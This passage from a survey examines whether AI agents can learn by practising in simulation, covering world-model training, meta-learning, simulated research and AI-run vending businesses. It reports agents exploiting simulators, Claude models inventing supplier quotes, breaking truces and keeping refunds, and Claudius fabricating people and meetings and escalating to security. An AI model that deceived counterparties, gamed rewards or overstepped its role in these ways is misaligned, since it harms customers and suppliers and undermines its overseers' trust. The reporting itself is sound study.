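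GPT-4o's results on another task can be compared more directly with the first experiment. In *Dyna-Mind*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had the model write a plan at each step of ALFWorld, ran the plan in the game, showed the model the results and asked it to revise the plan before the real move. Its success rate rose from 51.3% to 64.8%, whereas it had lost 4 points with Qian and colleagues' optional simulator. The tasks were different, and trial runs in ALFWorld didn't use up a turn, but GPT-4o probably also benefited from not having to decide when to run a simulation.

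### Teaching an agent to look ahead

Qian and colleagues think prompting alone rarely teaches a model when to simulate, and that agents will need training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites their result as a reason to make the prediction of environments part of a model's training from an early stage. Dyna-Mind instead teaches an agent to include predictions in its ordinary reasoning. Its first stage builds examples from real experience:

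1. From the current state, a model makes many short attempts in the environment. In ALFWorld it makes 24, of up to two steps each.
2. Another model estimates how promising the end of each attempt is.
3. A language model turns a selection of the attempts and their real results into a single passage of reasoning, which compares the options and chooses one.
4. The agent takes the chosen action, and the process repeats until the task ends.

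The agent being trained learns to write such passages without making the attempts. In the second stage, it practises whole tasks by reinforcement learning. In some rounds, it also sees what its plan would actually have led to and rewrites its reasoning. Training then makes it more likely to produce the improved reasoning without seeing the outcome first.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. In the table, the prediction score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent's imagined outcomes matched the real ones.

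| Training | Sokoban | ALFWorld | Prediction score in ALFWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 25.8% | 35.4% | 0.18 |
| First stage | 71.9% | 78.9% | 0.37 |
| First stage, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 87.0% | 0.38 |
| Both stages of Dyna-Mind | 82.5% | 92.5% | 0.43 |

The agent improved greatly, and part of the skill carried over to larger Sokoban boards. The agent solved 70.1% of them. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a virtual phone, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by the same method scored 40.7% on familiar types of task but 22.9% on new types.

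It's less clear that better prediction caused the improvement. In ALFWorld, the final agent succeeded in 92.5% of tasks with a prediction score of only 0.43. A copy trained on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, had nearly the same prediction score as the first-stage agent (0.34 against 0.37), but its success rate was almost 20 percentage points lower.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, give a further reason for doubt, although they tested other training methods. They rewarded a model for predicting the next observation in ALFWorld, which raised its success rate from 11.5% to 37.3%. They then trained a second copy to predict observations taken from the wrong moments. Its predictions became much worse than the untrained model's, but it still reached 34.6%. A third copy, rewarded at random, reached 30.4%. All the trained models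 repeated themselves less and compared possible actions more often, which may explain most of the gain. The same changes could explain most of the improvement that the Qwen Team saw after training an agent only to predict.

Dyna-Mind also needed a lot of real interaction. The first stage used only about 200 finished examples for each game and 128 for the phone, but every step of each example took many attempts that were then discarded. The second stage ran 300 rounds of 64 attempts for each game, or about 19,200 episodes. For the phone it ran 3,840 episodes, which at 15 to 20 minutes each is roughly 1,000 hours or more of phone time. The method also has to return to the same state repeatedly to try something else, which is easy with a game or a virtual phone but not with a customer.

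### An agent that plays its own environment

*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning without an outside environment. The agent calls a tool, such as a booking system, then writes the tool's reply itself and continues as if the reply were real. At the end, a checking program or another language model judges whether the agent completed the task, and training gives credit to both the actions and the invented replies. The developers took the tasks from an existing dataset and ran about 30,000 imagined attempts.

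This seems to invite model exploitation, because the policy now writes the simulator's output. An agent booking a seat on a full flight could invent a reply saying that one is free, and the reward doesn't compare that reply with a real one. Even so, training improved the agent's performance with tools it hadn't invented. An eight-billion-parameter model's average over three tool-use benchmarks rose from 28.5 to 32.9. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer service, it scored 36.7, compared with 31.2 after standard reinforcement learning. The four-billion-parameter version improved only slightly, from 26.4 to 27.1.

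The trained agent can also rehearse before acting, which is close to what practising in simulation requires. It plays through the task privately, assesses each attempt in writing, and condenses the assessments into notes for a single real attempt. With two rehearsals, its average over τ²-Bench and a set of multi-turn tool tasks rose from 36.7 to 40.9. When the untrained model did the rehearsing, the average was 36.8, so the extra computation alone didn't help.

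But in this test the agent chose its actions more randomly than usual, which lowered its score without rehearsal. At its usual setting, the same agent averages about 41 on these benchmarks with no rehearsal, so two rehearsals only offset the loss from the added randomness. Five rehearsals look more useful, since they raised the multi-turn score to 49.5, compared with 45.3 for the agent at its usual setting. Xu and colleagues ran each rehearsal test only once. They also fixed the number of rehearsals in advance, so the agent still didn't decide whether it needed to practise.

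*Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes a method that might help with that decision. The agent states its confidence in each prediction before it acts, and training rewards accurate predictions and justified confidence.

### What a capable agent must already know

A sufficiently capable agent may already contain a simulator. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves. One can work out a world model just by watching which actions the agent chooses for different goals.

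Suppose a robot's grasp works with an unknown probability $P$. Someone offers the robot two goals, of which it need achieve only one: either at most 70 of its next 100 grasps succeed, or more than 70 do. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot will choose the likelier goal, so its choice shows roughly whether $P$ is above or below 70%. By repeating the question with other thresholds, one can find where the choice switches and so estimate $P$. The error of the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

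$$|\hat P-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent achieves each goal at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. The estimate improves as the agent handles longer sequences of sub-goals. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model.

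The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of one half is at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error could be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and have almost no information about an accident that happens once in 1,000 attempts.

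The proof also assumes that the agent chooses its actions without randomness, in an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where it can see the whole state and can always get from any state to any other. That last condition excludes irreversible mistakes, which are the ones most worth rehearsing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state. The extended result requires a smaller set of goals but still assumes that no state is a dead end.

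An agent that contains a world model may still be unable to practise in it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. In the proof, an outsider extracts the model by giving the agent a carefully designed series of goals. The agent may have no way to set itself those goals. Even if it could, it would still have to decide when to consult the model and how to use the results, as Qian and colleagues' agents had to with their exact copy of the environment.

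The theorem also applies only to agents that are already competent in the environment. An agent that needs to rehearse an unfamiliar task isn't competent yet, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what it knows. Richens and colleagues expect that where an environment is too hard to model, agents will have to learn partly in the environment itself, at whatever speed it responds.

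## Learning rules trained on many tasks and tried on new ones

An agent that has to learn an unfamiliar task in the real environment may still learn it quickly if it has learned many other tasks before. That is the aim of meta-learning, which works through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns a single task by trial and error. The outer loop measures how well the agent did after that learning and adjusts how it learns, to improve the average result over a large set of tasks:

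$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim D}\left[R_m(\phi,k)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of training tasks, $m$ is one task from it, $\phi$ is everything that determines how the agent learns, and $R_m(\phi,k)$ is the agent's reward on task $m$ after $k$ attempts. Meta-learning produces a procedure that turns experience of a task into a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces the policy itself.

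If an agent is to learn how to practise from some tasks and use that skill on others, the procedure has to work on tasks outside $D$, where the formula gives no guarantee. A new task may come from the same software as the training tasks, combine familiar parts in a way that training never did, or contain something entirely new. An agent that can handle another task from the same software may still fail on one that contains something entirely new.

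OpenAI's robot hand learned to adjust to changes in its own hardware within seconds, but its task stayed the same. Two larger experiments varied the task as well.

### An agent that adapts within minutes

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in XLand, software that can generate more than $10^{40}$ different tasks. Each task takes place in a small three-dimensional world of coloured objects, which AdA sees through a first-person camera. The task has a goal and some rules. One rule, for example, replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. XLand can hide some or all of the rules, so AdA has to discover them by experiment.

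Each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, but AdA keeps its memory of what happened. In training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task before XLand erased its memory and gave it a new task. The outer loop changed the network's weights over many tasks. During a test the weights stay fixed, so AdA can store what it learns about a new task only in its memory.

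Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. The team therefore kept an archive of the tasks where AdA seemed to have the most room to improve, and trained it on those. This worked far better than training on random tasks.

The Adaptive Agents Team then tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that it had never seen. It improved with further attempts on more than 80% of them, and kept improving up to 13 attempts, more than twice as many as it ever had in training. On 30 tasks that the team designed by hand, its median score rose with each attempt about as fast as that of human players. The players complained of lag, so their scores may understate what people can do. In one of these tasks, AdA tried different pairs of objects in its early attempts, and once it had found the right pair, it collected those objects directly. After eight attempts it did nearly as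 well as a version of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks.

People could solve a few hand-made tasks that AdA could not. One required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in XLand. This is only one case, but it suggests that AdA could not adapt far beyond what its training had covered. The thousand generated tasks came from the same source as the training tasks, so AdA's results on them are weak evidence of how it would do on tasks of a different sort.

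Networks trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher than networks of the same size trained on 200 million. The gain was clearest on the tasks where AdA did worst, and the larger of two networks gained more from the bigger pool. So even 200 million tasks were too few to get the most out of these networks. Simple environments also limited how much a larger network could improve.

AdA can adapt to a new task in minutes because it trained for a very long time beforehand. The version in the main test trained for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play, while 13 attempts at a new task take less than nine minutes. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which describes a simpler and faster imitation of XLand, treats the need for much more training in exchange for faster learning later as a general limitation of the approach, because agents need thousands of different tasks before they generalise.

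### A learning rule discovered from games

AdA's way of learning is part of its network, so nobody can transfer it to a different agent. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a rule that any agent could use. People normally write such rules as equations, like the one that adjusts AlphaZero's network after each game. The Google DeepMind team replaced the equation with a second neural network, the meta-network, and called the result DiscoRL.

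1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first learning rule is useless.
2. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment. Every agent updates its own network as the shared meta-network directs.
3. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform after those updates, and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have altered their performance.
4. It changes the meta-network in the direction that improves performance, and the process repeats.

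Each agent also makes extra predictions that the researchers leave undefined, and the outer loop learns how to use them. Oh and colleagues later found that these predictions contained information about large upcoming rewards and about how random the agent's choices would soon be. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also used meta-learning to find what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions.

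The first rule, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier rules designed by people. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human tester gets 1. But the outer loop had optimised the rule for these same games, so the score is little evidence of whether it works on other tasks.

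Oh and colleagues therefore used Disco57 to train agents on two sets of games that had not been used to discover it, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then discovered a second rule, Disco103, from these two sets and the Atari games together, and tried both rules on Crafter (a simplified relative of Minecraft), the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL did better than the best existing rules or was competitive with them, even where the agent's observations and possible actions differed greatly from those in the Atari games. It also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it.

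The discovered rules improved as the training environments grew in number, variety and complexity, and as the agents gained more experience in them. This matches the result with AdA. It's also good evidence that a learning rule can carry over further than a policy, since a policy trained on Atari games would be no use in NetHack.

### What only the new task can supply

Oh and colleagues call their tests on new games "zero-shot", meaning that they did not adjust the learning rule for those games. The agents still started untrained and had to learn each game by playing it. AdA also needed attempts at most new tasks before it did well. Both experiments show that a way of learning can transfer to new tasks, but not that an agent can master those tasks without practising them.

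An example shows why some trials are unavoidable. Suppose a task has six objects, and exactly one of the 15 possible pairs makes something useful. If all pairs are equally likely, an agent that picks pairs at random and remembers nothing needs 15 tries on average. An agent that never repeats a failed pair needs eight. Meta-learning can teach an agent to keep track of its failures, but training on other tasks can't bring the average below eight, because the useful pair changes from task to task.

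The outer loop can do better only if the tasks have something in common. For example, if the useful pair usually includes the largest object, an agent can learn to try pairs with that object first. The agent still has to learn whatever is specific to the new task from the task itself, or from a simulator built by someone who knows about the task.

### Rehearsing an unfamiliar combination

Some tasks are new only in how they combine familiar parts. An agent that has learned how each part behaves could in principle work out a solution before acting. The Obelisk Team at the Astera Institute (2025) tested this in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, using a small network in a grid world. Zombies chase the agent and reduce its reward when they touch it. "Angels" wander and kill zombies on contact, which earns the agent reward. A "killer block" can destroy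 one creature or one door, and then disappears.

In the test task, the agent stands among four zombies with a single killer block nearby. There are two closed rooms, one holding a cow and the other holding angels. The best move is to break the door of the angels' room and let the angels deal with all four zombies. The more obvious move, killing a zombie with the block, leaves the agent unarmed against the other three. The Obelisk Team excluded training tasks that contained zombies, angels and killer blocks together, but allowed any two of them. The agent could therefore learn how each behaves, but it could not have learned this plan during training.

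The agent first runs three imagined trials of 30 steps in a learned world model and remembers what happened in each. It then has one trial in the actual environment, and only that trial counts towards its training reward. To encourage useful rehearsal, the researchers kept generating new training tasks and selected those where the agent did much better in its last trial than in its first.

The agent learned to use its rehearsals. As training went on, its score in the first imagined trial fell while its score in the final trial rose, presumably because it had learned to spend the first trial exploring. On the test task, it rarely opened the angels' door in the first rehearsal but opened it much more often by the end. Its final reward still stayed well below the maximum of 8. The main weakness was the world model, especially its predictions of what would happen next. When the agent rehearsed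 in an exact copy of the environment instead, it opened the right door in about 85% of its real trials.

The Obelisk Team tested whether the rehearsals caused this choice by changing the reward the agent received during rehearsal when an angel killed a zombie. The agent opened the angels' door 86% of the time with the normal reward of 2, 61% with no reward and 25% with a penalty of 4. Opening it may still be sensible with no reward, since the angels remove a threat. These results show that the agent used what it had seen in rehearsal, though perhaps with some leftover preference for that door.

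This comes closer than AdA or DiscoRL to a transferable skill of practising, because the agent solved an unfamiliar task without any real trial of it. But during training, all the rehearsals took place in the real environment, which the researchers reset after each one. They used the learned world model for rehearsals only in the test. The agent therefore learned to rehearse through a very large number of real trials, run in batches of 5,000. The world model also learned from recordings of the same environment. The skill carried over to one new combination of parts in a world whose rules never changed, which is a much smaller step than going from XLand to a kitchen.

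The team also fixed the number of rehearsals at three, as EnvACE did for its language agent, so the team's own agent never had to judge when it had practised enough.

### Predicting the results of research

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried rehearsal on a larger scale, in AI research itself. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, they trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how other, small language models are built and trained. A real trial means training a small model from scratch with the proposed change and measuring its error. The gain is a reference model's error minus the changed model's error, so a negative gain means the change made the model worse.

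Reinforcement learning needs scores for many proposals. Lin and colleagues got most of these scores from a simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which was given the results of past experiments and predicted the gain from each new proposal. They began with 100 real experiments. At three points during training, they ran some of the proposals the simulator then rated highest and added the real results to its input. Training used 200 real experiments and about 24,600 simulated ones. A real experiment cost roughly $200, so running one for every proposal would have cost nearly $5 million.

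They then tested the trained model on ten unseen development tasks, starting from various points in a series of earlier experiments. The model made four proposals from each starting point, and the team actually ran all of them. The table gives the results for ordinary language models, which write one token after another, and for diffusion language models, which fill in a text by removing noise. The units of gain differ between the two types, so gains can be compared only within a column.

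| Model making the proposals | Average gain, ordinary | Made things worse | Average gain, diffusion | Made things worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | 70.4% | −4.2 | 59.7% |
| The same, shown 300 real results | 4.0 | 40.8% | 4.0 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% | 2.0 | 38.9% |
| The same, shown 300 real results | 6.2 | 29.6% | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after simulated practice | 17.1 | 39.2% | 7.1 | 7.6% |

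Simulated practice gave the small model the highest average gain on both kinds of task, with fewer real experiments than the methods that relied on showing a model 300 results. On ordinary models, though, it beat GPT-6 Sol, which was shown 300 results, from only 51.7% of the starting points. Its higher average must come from some unusually large gains, and its proposals did harm more often. This trade-off suits a laboratory, which can discard a failed experiment and keep a successful one, but the practice did not make the model more reliable.

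The skill also carried over to a model family that neither the agent nor the simulator had records of. Lin and colleagues removed all Qwen3 models from training, then tested proposals for them. The average gain was 53.7, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with records from other families. The trained agent did better from 62.5% of the starting points, but this is consistent with 15 out of 24, which could be chance, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

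The first hundred real experiments gave the simulator a basis for its predictions, and the later ones corrected errors that training would otherwise have exploited. In one case, the simulator predicted that a change to the optimiser (the part of training that adjusts a network's weights) would clearly help a model called NanoChat, but in a real run the change did harm. The share of NanoChat proposals that used this change rose from 30% to 79% without any correction, but fell to 8% when the real result was added to the simulator's records.

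Lin and colleagues measured how often the simulator correctly picked the better of two proposals. Without new results, its accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% after 128 steps, which is worse than chance. The simulator had not changed, but the agent had moved towards proposals that the simulator misjudged. With regular corrections and a total of 236 real experiments, accuracy was still 61% at the end.

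The choice of experiments mattered a great deal. With 200 real experiments in every case, the average gain on ordinary models was 17.1 when the corrections came from the highest-rated proposals, 14.8 when the second hundred were random additions to the original records, and 10.8 when they were a random sample of the agent's current proposals. A real experiment is most useful where the simulator predicts a large reward, because training will move in that direction next.

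The trained agent still needs real trials on a new task. It makes a better proposal, partly by reading the real results of earlier experiments on that task, but someone then has to run the experiment to find out whether it works. Lin and colleagues also tested only single proposals, not whole research projects in which the agent would have to build on its own results.

### Whether skill has to come from the real world

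In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this kind of practice can't improve an agent very much. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed is responding to forecasts that AI systems will automate AI research inside a data centre and soon afterwards surpass people at everything else, and disputes them. The argument also applies to any agent meant to become good at a job before doing it.

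Reed observes that AI systems seem to get good at what they have had the chance to practise. The internet holds an enormous record of actual coding work, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. An agent that can write good advice about a negotiation may be hopeless at negotiating. A more efficient learning algorithm won't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

Reed thinks simulation can't fill the gap, for two reasons. First, an agent that has never had real feedback can't tell whether its score in a simulator reflects real skill. Reed mentions software repairs that passed automatic grading on the benchmark SWE-bench, almost half of which the software's maintainers would have rejected. Second, some of the information doesn't exist until the agent acts. How customers will respond to a new product depends on preferences that they reveal only by choosing, so even a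 perfect record of the past doesn't contain the answer. Reed compares this to spending weeks planning for a complicated board game and finding the plan worthless within five minutes of meeting the other players.

The best reply is in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought accepts that trained networks transfer badly but argues that learning algorithms transfer very well. AlphaZero's algorithm, for example, worked for both chess and Go. The transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sounds and controlling agents. So AI researchers in a data centre wouldn't have to simulate every job. They could develop an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and then gather those examples from real work within a few months.

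Reed anticipates part of this, and doubts that anyone could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without trying them on a varied set of real problems. DiscoRL is the most direct evidence. A rule discovered on one set of games worked on others without first being connected to the economy, as Forethought would expect. But it worked better when it was discovered in a wider variety of environments, as Reed's argument predicts. Those environments were also all games with an automatic score, which leaves open whether such a rule would still be a good one when feedback arrives weeks later or customers disagree about what they want.

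Forethought's examples, the transformer and AlphaZero, are weaker evidence than they look, because people remember them for having worked on many kinds of problem. Plenty of other algorithms did well only on the problem their inventors had in mind. Forethought partly allows for this, since it expects AI researchers to have some real tasks on which to check and improve their algorithms.

When Lin and colleagues left the simulator unchecked, the agent drifted towards proposals that only looked good, as Reed had feared. About a hundred well-chosen corrections prevented most of the damage, which suggests how much checking might be enough, at least in research on language models. That number depends on having an objective measure of success, which is available in that field but not in a negotiation.

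The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest about whether an agent can skip real trials. Forethought expects that AI companies will at first lack data on how to do most jobs, even after very rapid progress in AI research, and that their systems will learn those jobs from examples of the work. It argues that these systems will need far fewer examples than today's do. An agent that needs as many examples as a person could still need a lot, since people usually take months to become dependable in a new job and make some of their mistakes on real customers.

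## An AI shopkeeper and its customers, simulated and real

AI agents have run small businesses both in simulation and in reality, so we can compare how they did. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, released a simulated vending business in February 2025 and has since put agents in charge of real vending machines, a boutique and a café. It built the simulation to test agents, not to train them, and Anthropic says it did not specially train a model to run the shop in its office. The comparison can therefore show how well the simulator predicts real performance, but not whether practising in it would have produced a better shopkeeper.

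### The simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which an agent runs one vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt if it can't pay for ten days in a row. It searches the web for suppliers, orders by email, and instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which can cover more than 200 simulated days. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

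GPT-4o plays the suppliers, using information about real wholesalers to write its replies. The customers are a formula that runs once a day, and they can't talk to the agent. For each product, GPT-4o estimates a normal price, the daily sales at that price, and how strongly sales react to price changes. For example, if a 1% price rise cuts sales by 2%, charging 10% above the normal price cuts them by about 20%. The formula then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some random variation.

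Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person do the task once, for five hours.

| Shopkeeper | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | (one run only) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

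Many of the breakdowns began when the agent received an email with a delivery date and assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning, although they would come later in the day. The second agent then couldn't find them. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that its account was still losing $2 a day, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. A full memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns, because the day a model stopped selling had little to do with the day its memory filled up, and a model with more memory did worse.

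The current version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full simulated year and scores the agent by its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a variant where three models ran competing machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because each agent's result depended on its rivals.

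Newer models have drawn attention more for ruthlessness than for breakdowns. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers, broke 11 pricing truces with competitors, and paid customers only $8.54 over six runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 also invented rival quotes. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. Training agents to maximise earnings in this simulation would therefore risk teaching them to cheat, unless the simulated customers and suppliers made cheating unprofitable.

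### The shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, played the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message Claudius on Slack, the office chat system.

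Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but it lost money. Customers talked it into discount codes, then into applying the discounts to prices it had already quoted, and sometimes into giving things away. One employee's request for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, started a fashion for metal cubes, which Claudius sold at a loss. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced it would end the discounts, but offered them again within days. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

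On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after inventing a meeting in which someone had explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

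### What made the shop profitable

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the second report on the shop, describes what changed by December. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had software to track customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links, so customers could pay before it placed an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

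Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure for each new product request, researching the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Better instructions also reduced the unwise discounts.

A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. The two agents also spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, which probably explains why the chief executive shared so many of Claudius's weaknesses.

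It's hard to know how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made several at once. By then customers had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, so it faced an easier test in that respect.

The customers had moved on to other tricks. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that an employee had been elected to the job. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for less than the minimum wage.

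The *Wall Street Journal* then let its reporters try the AI shopkeeper. Futurism reports that the newsroom's agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) adds that the journalists talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory.

### Which failures the simulation had shown

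The original Vending-Bench came out shortly before the office shop opened, so we can check which of the shop's problems it had already revealed.

| Failure in the real shop | Had it appeared in Vending-Bench? | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a false belief as fact and escalating | Yes, as in the email to the FBI | Unclear; Claudius recovered by itself |
| Forgetting its own decisions | Yes, agents forgot orders | Probably record-keeping tools and fixed procedures |
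| Charging too little | Partly; GPT-4o mini set prices too low | Visible costs and compulsory price research |
| Granting discounts and gifts on request | No | Better instructions, and customers who lost interest |
| Accepting false claims and risky proposals | No | People who stepped in |

Vending-Bench was good at revealing problems that an agent can cause by itself over a long period. Its customers couldn't say anything, so it missed problems that begin with something a customer says.

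The numbers are harder to compare because Backlund and Petersson tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the first shop used Sonnet 3.7 with different tools. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality. Different models may also partly explain why Claudius gave too much away while the later simulated shopkeepers wouldn't pay refunds. But a simulated customer who asks for a refund is also much easier to ignore than a colleague who keeps sending messages.

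Anthropic's employees weren't ordinary customers, since many were trying to make Claudius misbehave. Most of the other early machines had similar customers. By August 2025 there were seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies and other organisations close to the field, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Shops that are open to the public give a fairer idea of normal business.

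### Shops open to the public

Andon Market, a store run by an AI agent named Luna, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, while human employees greet customers and fill the shelves.

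Luna soon made mistakes with work schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It still predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the policy it had written. If a newspaper's visit, summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), was typical, the shop had no customers by September and was losing money fast.

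Some of these problems had appeared in simulation. Even in its best Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it already had stock in storage. But Vending-Bench gave every product a baseline of daily sales, so an agent never had to persuade anyone to come in. The simulation also had no employees who could arrive late.

An agent named Mona seems to have made a better start at a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favourable account from about two weeks after Mona took over, but that is too soon to judge, because a café run by an AI attracts curious visitors at first. In these businesses, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent interviewed applicants by phone and hired a barista.

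### Customers played by a language model

A simulated customer who talks is an improvement on a formula. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has used one since 2024. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following a written description of what that person wants, such as to return one item and exchange another. This makes the simulated customer a language world model of a person. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in a database and has to obey the company's rules. It passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

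In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people, who together completed each of the 165 tasks three times with the same agent. They then compared these people with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at once, rarely sounded unsure, and, when the agent made a mistake, quietly changed course instead of complaining. This made the agent's job easier and raised its success rate above what it achieved with people.

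An average success rate can hide large errors if the simulator makes some tasks too easy and others too hard. Zhou and colleagues therefore sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

where $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The result, called the expected calibration error, is the typical size of the difference, whichever direction it goes in.

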